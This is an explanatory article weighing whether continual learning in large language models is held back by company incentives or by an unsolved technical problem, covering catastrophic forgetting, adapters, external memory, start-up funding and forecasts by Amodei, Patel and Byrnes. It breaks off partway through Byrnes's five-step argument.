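# Is continual learning in AI held back by economics or by a technical barrier?

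## What continual learning means and what current models do instead

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep improving from new experience without losing the abilities it already has. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes it as "acquiring, refining, retaining, and applying knowledge from experience". *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) traces the term to work by Mark Ring in 1994. Researchers also use "lifelong learning" and "incremental learning" for much the same thing.

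People learn like this all the time, but the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not, because their makers stop training a model before selling it, and it then stays fixed while people use it. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), brought this gap to wide attention. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.) Since then, people have argued over whether companies have had too little reason to close the gap, nobody yet knows how to close it, or it will turn out not to matter.

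### From training to release

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each unit influences the next. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the network over books, websites and papers, and the network predicts each next token. The "loss" for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. These losses are averaged over the text. After each batch, an algorithm works out which direction would have lowered the loss for every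 weight, and shifts the weight slightly that way. After enough of these shifts, the weights hold grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good answers, so that the model answers a question instead of continuing the text. In the last stage, alignment, people judge which answers are better, and the developer adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely.

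After that the developer freezes the model, so its weights don't change after release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them either, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, points out. One reason for freezing the weights is that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that each of these refers to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, the records no longer describe the model in use.

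The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no AI company had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. That still seems to be true. In October 2026, Google researchers presented a method that moves recently learned material into a model's long-term weights during a scheduled "sleep" phase. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treated the method as a design that might one day be released.

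### How a frozen model takes in new information

A model with frozen weights can still use information it did not have at release. One example is an assistant that runs on such a model and that an accounting firm is in its first year of using.

In January an accountant pastes a client's ledger into the chat along with two reconciliations that she has corrected by hand, and the assistant's next reconciliation follows her corrections. This is in-context learning. The network computes each new token from all the text in its context, so different text produces different behaviour from the same weights. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once, and several models accept one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes the model's working record of this text as short-term memory, which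 preserves fine detail but grows with every token and doesn't extend beyond the window or the session. When the accountant opens a new chat the next morning, the model no longer has her corrections. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) therefore calls "learning" a misnomer here for anyone who thinks that learning requires a permanent change in the system.

The usual fix is external memory. In the simplest version, retrieval, software searches the firm's documents for passages relevant to the question and places them in the context window. In a more ambitious version, the model writes its own notes. *Learning on the Job*, by Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), describes one such system. All three work for The Memory Company, which develops it. After each task the model receives feedback, which may be only the word "right" or "wrong", and writes a single rule of the form "when this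 happens, do that". It files the rule under the question a future assistant would likely ask during a similar task. The system accepts no notes while a task is running, so that a confident mistake does not become a rule.

All of this still reaches the model as text. *Memento-Skills* (2026) states that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation must come from the input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* emphasises an advantage of this arrangement. An operator can delete a bad document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights.

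The firm could also have the model's weights updated. In periodic fine-tuning, an operator collects examples from use, trains the model further on them, and releases a new version that is also frozen. Wilf-Townsend reports that Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates the model behind its Tab feature several times a day. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory sells periodic fine-tuning as a service. A customer picks an open model and connects it to the software its staff use, and the platform retrains the model on data about how well it did.

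Another form of fine-tuning uses fewer computing resources. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Suppose one block of the network is a table W with 4,096 rows and columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million of its numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), so the network computes with W + BA and training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. Because W never changes, the firm can remove the adapter to restore the original model. Teaching slides from Monash NLP list easy rollback and combination among the method's advantages. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is good for small amendments but useless for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The extent of that limitation is part of the dispute.

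The last route is to replace the model with a new one that the developer has trained on more recent data. The new model may have learned about events in the world up to its cutoff date, but it won't have learned what happened inside the firm unless someone put that into the training data. The firm can still use its written notes with the new model, but generally not an adapter, because the adapter modifies the old model's weights.

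### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

The main scientific reason developers don't simply leave the training algorithm running is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. A network that handles both invoices and tax returns uses the same weights for both. Chen and colleagues define the goal of continual learning as the lowest total loss over every task from the first to the last. But while the network trains on tax returns, the corrections come from tax returns alone, and nothing in the calculation prevents changes that can ruin its handling of invoices. Researchers measure the damage as backward transfer, which is accuracy on an old task after all later training minus accuracy just after the network learned that task, averaged over the old tasks. If the assistant coded 80 percent of invoices correctly in March and 55 percent after its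 tax training in June, its backward transfer is minus 25 points. Researchers first saw the effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. How badly it affects today's models under careful retraining is an empirical question on which researchers disagree somewhat.

Forgetting is one side of a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (the capacity to acquire new ones). A frozen model's weights have perfect stability and no plasticity, while unrestrained fine-tuning is near the other extreme. The standard remedies increase stability, but each has some drawback. A developer can mix old examples into the new training data, restrict changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or add new weights for each new task. Too much stability is also a problem. When the tax authority changes a threshold, the assistant has to give up the old figure without losing its grasp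 of double-entry bookkeeping. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study from Berkeley, calls the failure to do this "catastrophic memorizing". A slower problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning anything new after long training, whether or not it remembers what it learned before.

### Three things that people call continual learning

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "continual learning" to mean several different abilities. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) even applies the term to updating the software around a frozen model (its instructions, tools and memory) so that the system gains new behaviour without losing old behaviour that was reliable. This usage differs in where the learning is stored. What stands in the way depends more on what the assistant is supposed to learn, and three cases need to be distinguished.

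The most modest form of continual learning is keeping new facts. Suppose that in February a client moves its financial year-end from December to June. In November, an assistant that keeps new facts will use the June date instead of the December one without a reminder.

Getting better at the job through feedback is harder. Reviewers send work back all year. One partner wants every estimate traced to a source document, while another cares mainly about related-party transactions. Few of these preferences are written down, and the reviewers may not be able to state them fully. Ordinary work still produces signals, and Tablan and colleagues list several: whether the customer accepted the proposed solution, whether a worker had to edit the draft, and whether the result passed a compliance check. A human trainee develops judgement from a few hundred such signals, and by December she does well on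 files unlike any she has seen corrected. To learn on the job in this sense, the assistant would have to do the same.

The third is to build new concepts over years. Suppose clients in one trade keep failing within months of a clean audit. An accountant who has watched this for a decade may notice that the failures share an odd pattern in returned goods. She names the pattern, and from then on she reads her other files differently. No manual contained the idea, and no reviewer could have marked her right or wrong for having it. In its first year, the assistant could only begin to do this. It would notice that a few files resemble each other in a way no existing category covers, and keep that observation in a form it could build on in the second year.

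Some experimental evidence supports treating these as separate abilities. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same series of tests, using one open model with eight billion parameters. A method that keeps the model close to its own earlier answers during training was best at accumulating skills from three unrelated tasks. But it did badly at replacing facts that had changed on Wikipedia, and it corrupted facts that should have stayed the same. A form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) showed nearly the reverse pattern. Among the methods that rewrite the weights, it handled changed facts best, but it lost accuracy when the reward was noisy, as in a test on predicting share prices. The paper concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability". It acknowledges that one small model is weak evidence for ranking the methods. None of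 its tests comes close to building concepts over years.

### Practical obstacle or technical barrier

The dispute needs a test that both sides could accept. If spending far more money and engineering effort on known methods would produce continual learning, the obstacle is practical. If, even with that spending, continual learning would require a method nobody has found yet, the barrier is technical. A method counts as known once someone has shown that it works, even at a small scale.

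For new facts, the barrier is mostly practical. The assistant can look up the client's new year-end in a file. Keeping the file current and making sure the search finds it takes work, but no research breakthrough. The problem is harder if you want the fact in the weights, where the model could use it in its reasoning without a lookup, because changing the weights again risks damaging related facts.

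The test is hardest to apply to improvement through feedback. In a comment on Patel's essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that current systems are worse than people on the job at reliably judging whether their own work went well and at learning much from each example. He regards both as differences of degree, and both as shrinking. But a difference of degree is a practical obstacle only if spending closes it, and a large one can be as disabling as a difference in kind. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten considered an agent that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person. It would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new colleague learns from five to ten, and no office will provide that many.

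The case for a technical barrier is strongest for learning new concepts. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a machine with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from whatever experience came along, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. According to the article, nobody has yet demonstrated this. The lack of a demonstration does not rule out that money could produce one, particularly for an ability that takes years to become apparent.

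A technical barrier could take a short or a long time to overcome. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects a major change in the algorithms but, according to Transformer, thinks the solution is only "three or four or five" big papers away. Patel, in a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, expects continual learning to arrive gradually, with an early version soon and a human-level version five to ten years after that. A practical obstacle can last just as long if removing it takes more chips or money than anyone is willing to commit.

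### The three positions

The economic view is that companies could build models that keep learning if they invested heavily in existing methods, but they haven't because frozen models sell well and a better one is always a few months away. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called the lack of continual learning "more a matter of practicality and economics than a real technical limitation".

Those who think the barrier is technical reply that companies badly want continual learning and would already sell it if they knew how. They argue that no known method lets a large model gain lasting new abilities from sparse, messy experience without harming its old ones, and that spending more on the same methods would not change that.

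The third position is that the weights can stay frozen because longer context windows, better notes and stronger models will together do whatever an employer wants from learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to yield "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

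## The case that companies have had little reason to build it

The plainest statement of the economic view is a blog comment. In May 2026, Scott Alexander published an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about whether AI progress will level off, and two readers argued about continual learning in the comments. Neither offered any data, and both were guessing at what AI companies intend, so the exchange can be judged only on its reasoning.

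The first reader, who blamed "practicality and economics", argued roughly that scaling still works, and that large companies would find continual learning much more attractive if it stopped working. They train a new model every couple of months, so there is little sense in building a frontier model that learns slowly from use. The customers would mostly be firms that wanted a model to get better at their own work. Each would need its own fork, a separate copy of the weights that drifts away from the main one, and would have to start over whenever the developer upgraded the main model. By this reasoning, a sensible company would put its researchers on something else.

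### Frozen models sell

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, illustrates the first step. In July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Alex Kantrowitz of the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that revenue had grown from $1 billion to perhaps $4.5 billion in half a year, figures that appear to be annual rates. *AI #190*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), gave the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Anthropic earned this revenue, at about fifteen times the mid-2025 rate, with models whose weights were frozen.

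The method behind those models has also kept producing improvements. In November 2026 OpenAI published a history of its base models' perplexity, which had improved over time, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average training loss. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of 10, which is the uncertainty of picking among ten equally likely next tokens. Better data and better algorithms lower perplexity too, so the trend does not isolate the effect of scale. That hardly matters for the incentive argument, because the company gets the improvement before release, whatever its source, and can freeze the weights afterwards.

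Amodei has gone further and argued that AI companies lose relatively little without this ability. He told Kantrowitz that a Nobel laureate who couldn't read new textbooks or absorb new information would be handicapped, but that ten million such laureates would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology. In February 2026 he told Patel that existing methods were enough to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, with or without learning on the job. Amodei has an interest in saying this, because Anthropic sells frozen models. But his view is still useful evidence about incentives, because he helps decide where Anthropic's money goes, and a chief executive who believes existing methods are enough has less reason to hurry to develop continual learning.

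The incentive to build a learning model depends on how much more it would earn than a frozen one, which can't be worked out from sales of frozen models. The difference could be large. In a 2026 survey of 1,719 executives by the consultancy McKinsey, 80 percent said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said that it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) attributes part of this gap to know-how that only a few experts have and that never reaches the model. The article is about a start-up that sells a remedy, and a survey of executives can't establish the cause. But if the explanation is even partly right, companies have been missing out on a good deal of money.

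### Learning that goes out with the old model

The second step in the reader's argument, that models don't last, is easy to confirm. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn of 2026 and followed it with Gemini Neon by late November, according to thezvi's newsletters. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 that month, and Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

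Suppose the accounting firm's assistant learns at a steady rate and loses everything it has learned at each upgrade. If the firm upgrades every three months, the assistant has between zero and three months of experience, or six weeks on average. If it upgraded every two years, the average would be a year. An assistant that averages six weeks of experience is not worth much extra investment, particularly when its replacement arrives with better general abilities that the firm did nothing to teach.

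But nothing forces the firm to upgrade. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged that GPT 6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. A firm whose model had spent months learning its clients' books would have a stronger reason to keep it. The firm could also save the corrections and train the next model on them. It would have to pay for the training again, but it wouldn't have to collect the corrections again.

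Rapid releases discourage continual learning only because developers lack a cheap and reliable way to transfer what one model has learned to the next. With such a method, an assistant would keep its experience through each upgrade, so this part of the economic argument depends on a technical gap. The size of the gap depends on what the assistant has learned. If saved examples are enough to reproduce that learning, the obstacle is the recurring cost of training each new model on them. Transferring judgement built up over many unrecorded cases would take more than retraining on saved examples.

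### The customers

The reader expected demand to come mostly from enterprises and seemed to regard that as a limitation, but enterprises are Anthropic's main business. In the 2025 interview, Amodei said that most of the company's sales came through its API, which other firms use to build on Claude, and that he expected business use of AI to exceed consumer use. A feature that appeals mainly to enterprises would therefore appeal to the customers Anthropic most wants. Having to keep a separate version of the model for each customer is a more serious difficulty, because a developer serves a model most cheaply when thousands of requests share the same weights.

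It is less clear whether those customers are asking for continual learning. Amodei told Patel that the complaint that the model "hasn't worked at the company for a year" is not high on the list for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. He added that some Anthropic engineers no longer write any code. A model reads the codebase into its context and learns in minutes what would take a new engineer months.

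Patel replied that programming is unusual because a codebase already records most of what a newcomer has to learn, and he doubted that many other jobs have such a record. He gave his own podcast as an example. A language model does "a seven-out-of-ten job" of finding the best clips in a transcript, but he can't help it improve over the following months as he would an employee, so he still hires people. The accounting firm is closer to Patel's case than to Amodei's, because the partners' preferences are mostly unwritten. The fact that programmers don't complain is therefore weak evidence about everybody else, though it helps explain why a company that earns so much from programmers might see little need for continual learning.

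### What the companies do instead

Developers put a large share of their effort into teaching models skills before release. Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of firms that build reinforcement-learning environments in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. These environments are practice versions of workplace tools, such as web browsers or spreadsheets, in which the model attempts a task and a program scores the result. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says developers spend billions of dollars paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

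Developers have an obvious commercial reason for this spending. A developer that teaches a model to use Excel during training pays once and sells the skill to every customer, whereas a model that learned Excel on the job would have to learn it again at each firm. Patel accepts this defence for common tools but rejects it for everything specific to a company, which he thinks makes up far more of most jobs than people suppose. One of his examples is a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. A developer could train a model to do that, but slides look different in each laboratory, and nobody is going to build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory.

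Patel concludes that the companies expect their models to stay bad at learning on the job, since otherwise all this preparation would be a waste. That inference seems too strong. A company would spend the money in the same way if it could build a learning model but found shared skills more profitable for now, so the spending is consistent with both the economic and the technical explanation.

The example of Cursor, a coding company, better supports the economic view. Cursor retrains the model behind its Tab feature several times a day. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores, so feedback is plentiful and free to collect. All users share one model, so Cursor doesn't need to maintain separate versions. Under these favourable economic conditions, the company has used known methods to build frequent weight updates into a product. However, Tab performs one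 narrow task, and most jobs don't supply a similar stream of feedback.

### Is everyone already trying?

The second reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that AI companies are in a race to AGI and must be working on every approach they can find. The reader suggested that Ilya Sutskever is doing this at Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI. But the reader agreed that researchers would not commit fully to a new approach until scaling stalls. The two readers disagree less than it first appears, since both think that companies are making some effort and could make much more.

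"I think we're working on that too," Amodei told Patel of continual learning in February 2026, adding that he imagined others were as well and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One idea he gave was to lengthen the context, which he called an engineering problem of training on longer texts and storing the model's working memory across many chips. A longer context does not change the weights, so some of what laboratories call work on continual learning may reflect the rival view that frozen models are enough. Amodei did not say how many people or chips Anthropic devotes to changing weights after release, so outsiders cannot tell whether that work is a serious attempt or a side project.

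Companies do have a motive to pursue continual learning. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel notes that a customer can now start a piece of software with OpenAI's Codex, finish it with Claude Code, and lose nothing by switching. Once a model has improved through months of work for a firm, switching would be like replacing an employee who knows the organisation with a stranger. The supplier could then charge much more. A popular model would also receive more feedback and pull further ahead. Patel expects laboratories to want these advantages enough to subsidise customers who let a model train on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

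Eight months earlier, Patel had been much less impressed by such advantages. He predicted that once one laboratory made some progress on continual learning, the others would work out how and copy it. He also said that the advantages people had previously expected from user data had done little to reduce competition. The two positions are partly compatible. A rival can copy a method without obtaining the experience that a particular customer's model has accumulated, so lock-in could survive even if no laboratory kept a technical lead. Being first would then add only modestly to the large reward for having the ability at all.

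"Little reason" is therefore too strong. The more defensible argument is about opportunity cost. Companies can profit from lock-in only if the research succeeds, and nobody can say when it will. Scaling uses the same researchers and chips, and every round so far has been worthwhile. So a company can want continual learning a great deal and still keep putting it off.

### Two forecasts from Anthropic

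People who think the problem is easy often cite a remark Amodei made in an interview that premiered on 30 July 2025. Kantrowitz had read him Patel's complaint that a model is stuck with the abilities it has "out of the box". Amodei answered that there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed, and that scale "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" would solve it. He didn't describe the evidence, but he offered reasoning as a precedent. Two years earlier, he said, it had looked like a fundamental obstacle, and then reinforcement learning, with room for the model to write down its working, turned out to be enough. For continual learning he suggested two nested loops, an inner one in which an agent learns within a single episode of work and an outer one in which it learns across episodes.

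Money can buy scale, but a person still has to come up with a slightly different way of thinking, which reasoning also needed. The precedent therefore fits a low technical barrier better than a lack of commercial motive, which Amodei never mentioned. His optimism counts slightly against the economic view, because if the problem was fairly easy in July 2025, even a modest incentive should have been enough to solve it, yet customers still did not have the result by December 2026.

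Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) reports that he said this on the podcast No Priors. The blog is written largely by an AI model, which makes it a poor authority, but the attribution is plausible because No Priors lists Douglas among the guests on an episode of predictions for 2026. It is unclear from his wording what would count as satisfying, or whether a solution that Anthropic kept to itself would qualify.

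### New money

Investors took an interest during 2026. In April, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) compared a language model to the amnesiac in the film *Memento* in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an essay on the website of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By the end of the year, several start-ups were offering some form of learning after release. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the largest funding round in the table below, and UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round* relayed the terms of another. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* covered First Person Labs, and Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) introduced a Chinese entrant, Mind Lab. Two more companies appeared in podcast interviews by the investor Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton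 and Khurram Javed* and *Memory and Continual Learning*.

| Who | What they are building | Money and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noeri | A system that improves the instructions, tools and software around a model, and sometimes its weights | $110M, November 2026 | Noeri |
| Trajectory | A platform that retrains open models on customers' feedback | $45M at a $300M valuation, about a year after its founding | UA.News |
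| Devotion AI Labs | A model that learns how an organisation works and rewrites prompts before they reach a frontier model | Founded in 2026 | Tech.eu |
| First Person Labs | Highly personalised models | Founded about seven months before its November 2026 launch | Hornstein |
| Mind Lab | Tools to make training a model as simple as using one | In the Chinese press by September 2026 | Founder Park |
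| Oak Lab | A very large model that keeps learning on 20 watts of power | – | Sequoia Capital |
| Engram | Models that hold a team's knowledge in their weights | – | Sequoia Capital |
| Google Research | Titans and Nested Learning, designs in which part of the model keeps updating | December 2024 and November 2025 | Transformer |
| Anthropic | Longer contexts, among other ideas | "Working on that", February 2026 | Patel |

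Adaption Labs, Core Automation, Ineffable Intelligence and NeoCognition are also in the field, so these rounds understate the total. Thinking Machines Lab overlaps with the field, and Trajectory counts its fine-tuning service, Tinker, as a competitor. AMI, Yann LeCun's company, should be counted separately because it works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will develop.

The Noeri and Trajectory rounds together come to $155 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about 4,700 times what the two start-ups raised. Even if the whole field had raised twenty times as much, the total would be less than half a percent of the four companies' planned spending.

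Comparing the start-ups' funding with the $725 billion in capital spending gives only a rough idea of how neglected continual learning is. Capital spending pays for buildings and chips, which would run a learning model as readily as a frozen one. Even a well-funded research team costs far less than a data centre. The start-ups' money has to last several years, while the $725 billion covers one year. The large laboratories don't publish what they spend internally on continual learning, which may well exceed everything the start-ups have raised. The figures do show that outside investors have put comparatively little money into continual learning so far.

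The start-ups' products are more informative than the amounts they raised. Devotion changes the text that goes into the frontier model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Mark Girolami, its chief scientist and a professor at Cambridge, told Tech.eu that he sees the failure to learn from an organisation's experience as primarily a matter of how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily a fundamental limit of the architecture. Noeri changes a model's weights only "where it pays off", and sends every proposed change to a person for approval. Trajectory retrains models by periodic fine-tuning, which developers have known how to do for years. Much of this is ordinary engineering with known methods, which is what people who hold the economic view would recommend.

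Some of the founders are less sure that engineering is enough. Noeri's central task is to get specialised work done well without paying for the most expensive model, and the company, started by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, describes this as an open research problem. Ronak Malde, one of Trajectory's founders, gave a talk in 2026 on how much useful training signal goes to waste when people use AI. In its summary, AI Engineer (2026) describes the technical question as how to arrive at "a learning algorithm that fits actual usage", so Trajectory presumably did not have one yet.

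### The forecasts in December 2026

By the start of December, no large laboratory appeared to have released a general-purpose model that keeps learning from ordinary use. Hornstein's November account of the leading products describes ChatGPT as remembering details about its users and Claude Code as taking notes on their preferences through a feature called "auto memory", both of which are external memory. Noeri's launch announcement that month described today's models as frozen once training is done, and Tech.eu wrote in December that the models enterprises use must be guided repeatedly, like new employees. Start-ups have an incentive to stress the gap they hope to fill, but Patel, who has no such product to sell, also wrote about continual learning in August as something still to come. Google's researchers presented a "sleep" method in October, but it was a research result that customers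 could not buy.

With four weeks of the year left, Douglas's forecast has therefore almost certainly failed. It could be defended by counting good notes as a satisfying solution, but then it is hard to see what was still unsolved when he spoke. It is also possible that Anthropic has the answer and hasn't released it. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June, so a delay of several months would not be new. But then only Anthropic's staff could check the forecast, which makes it of little use to anyone else.

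In December 2025, Patel predicted that laboratories would "probably" release something in 2026 that they called continual learning and that would be real progress, but that the human-level version would take another five to ten years. The first part looks wrong for the large laboratories, which he evidently had in mind, because they shipped their features under the name "memory". It looks half right if Trajectory counts. Trajectory sells retraining from feedback as continuous learning to customers such as Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, but periodic fine-tuning existed long before that label. Nobody can judge the second part until the 2030s. It has held up better than Douglas's forecast so far, but one year is a small part of the interval.

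Amodei's own estimate from February 2026, a good chance within a year or two, runs to early 2028 and is still open.

### What slow progress would show

It is too early to conclude from the start-ups' lack of results, despite the money invested in them, that the barrier is technical. Most are around a year old or younger, and none can afford to train at the scale of a frontier laboratory. Small companies with so little computing power should be struggling at this stage whether the barrier is technical or, as the economic view holds, the job needs heavy spending on known methods.

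Slow progress at the large laboratories is stronger evidence of a technical barrier than slow progress at start-ups. The large laboratories have the chips, they could benefit from customer lock-in, and at least one says it is working on the problem. Each further year without a result makes it harder to maintain that they could do it whenever they chose. Defenders of the economic view can always answer that the laboratories haven't really tried, and outsiders can't refute this while internal budgets stay secret. If a laboratory announced a frontier-scale training run devoted to continual learning and then had nothing to show for it, that would do far more to settle the question than another ten start-ups could.

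Success could also be consistent with either view. If investors put in ten times as much and a working system appeared in 2028, the money might have scaled up existing methods, as the economic view predicts, or paid for years of research that led to a new one. In the second case, weak incentives would only have delayed the search for a way past a technical barrier.

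## The case that current methods cannot do it

Patel came to the technical view by trying to use language models in his own work. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast that used models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and write essays with him passage by passage. Language models should suit these tasks, which are short and have language as both input and output. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, he rated the results five out of ten and complained that the models, unlike his human editors, never got better.

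### Written instructions and practice

Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third. No child would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, because a player has to hear her own sound and adjust. Rewriting a model's instructions has the same problem, since the model starts each new conversation without any practice.

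The comparison is a little unfair to language models. A model has already absorbed an enormous amount of writing, so it is less like a child than like an experienced musician, who can do a lot with a page of notes. The comparison works best for skills that nobody can fully put into words, such as taste in prose. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its early suggestions are bad, so he rewrites the paragraph himself and shows the model his version. Its suggestions then improve, but the improvement is lost when the session ends.

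Summaries only partly help. Claude Code condenses a long session into a summary and continues from it. Patel found that it would then often undo an optimisation he had worked hard to find with the model, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to work even less well outside software, where less of the work is already in text.

Patel also considers changing the model's weights through reinforcement fine-tuning, but he points out that his editors learned their jobs without anyone building a practice environment for each part. A smarter model might turn a vague remark from him into a set of practice problems and train itself on them. He thinks that would be really hard, and he sees no obvious way to fit continuous learning into models of this kind.

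In a comment on the essay, Greenblatt replied that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve the problem for Patel's exact podcasting tasks, but that nobody offers it as an easy feature. This is the economic view applied to Patel's own example. Greenblatt was giving a judgement and had no trial to report, but a trial would not cost much, so this part of the dispute is unusually easy to test.

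### Training for each task in advance

Companies' spending on teaching models skills in advance, which Patel emphasised in a December 2025 essay, is weak evidence that models can't learn on the job. The essay's example of a biologist who has to recognise macrophages on her slides supports that claim better.

At a dinner, a biologist cited identifying dots in images as an example of work that AI would struggle with. An AI researcher there replied that image classification is a textbook deep learning problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute this, but he points out that most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day, and that these change from day to day. A new technician doesn't need a training pipeline for each one. When the biologist tells him that a dot is only debris, he looks more carefully at the next one.

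Whether this is a technical barrier depends on what the spending is meant to achieve. If an engineer could teach a model to recognise one laboratory's macrophages in a week, known methods work, and the obstacle is the cost of doing the same for every small task in every laboratory. That obstacle is practical, though it might never go away. But Patel wants a system that can learn from the biologist's passing remark and generalise from it as the technician does. If no known method can do that, the barrier is technical, and hiring more engineers to apply those methods won't remove it.

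Some people defend the spending on advance training as a way to build an automated AI researcher, and they expect millions of copies of it to work out how AI can learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. One reader of his essay replied that the automated researchers would only need to speed up ordinary research enough to cut the remaining five to fifteen years of work to one to three. This reader accepts that a method is missing and is predicting how long the technical barrier would last.

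The same reader suggested treating all the copies of a model as one learner. Together they might need a thousand times as many examples as a person, but tens of thousands of copies at work could collect them quickly and build the training environments themselves. This could work well for tasks that many copies encounter, but it would help less with one laboratory's slides, which few copies would see. The reader also made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into separate wars to collect examples.

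### Byrnes's argument about frozen models

Patel sees no obvious way for language models to learn continuously. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in a 2026 essay that they can't while their weights stay frozen, because training a network to imitate a learner does not produce a learner.

One of his main examples of real learning is the Deep Q-network, which DeepMind used in 2013 to play Atari games. The network takes in the screen and gives each possible move a value, Q, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each move, the algorithm compares that estimate with a slightly better informed one:

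target = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the reward just received and γ is a discount factor slightly below one. Suppose the network estimated a move's value at 2.0, the move earned one point, and the best move on the next screen has an estimated value of 3.0. With γ at 0.99, the target is 3.97, so the estimate was 1.97 too low, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise it. Over millions of moves, this rule can train a network that starts with random weights to play a game such as Breakout well, without examples of expert play.

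Byrnes complains that people who discuss continual learning in language models often think only about losing track of information. The Deep Q-network does something more ambitious. It builds new skills on top of earlier ones and finds strategies that nobody has shown it. His argument that a frozen model can't be trained to do the same has five steps:

1. A real learning algorithm improves by changing its weights over millions of steps, and later changes build on earlier ones.
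2. A frozen transformer (the network design behind current language models) can't change its weights. Whatever it works out about the text in front of it exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates along the way.
3. Imitation training finds the closest match among the things a transformer can calculate in a forward pass, which is one run from input to output. It can't find anything outside that set.
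4. The set does not include another large learning algorithm, with its own network and its own update rule, as it runs and changes over millions of steps.
5. Imitation training therefore can't produce a frozen model that goes on learning as the original did.

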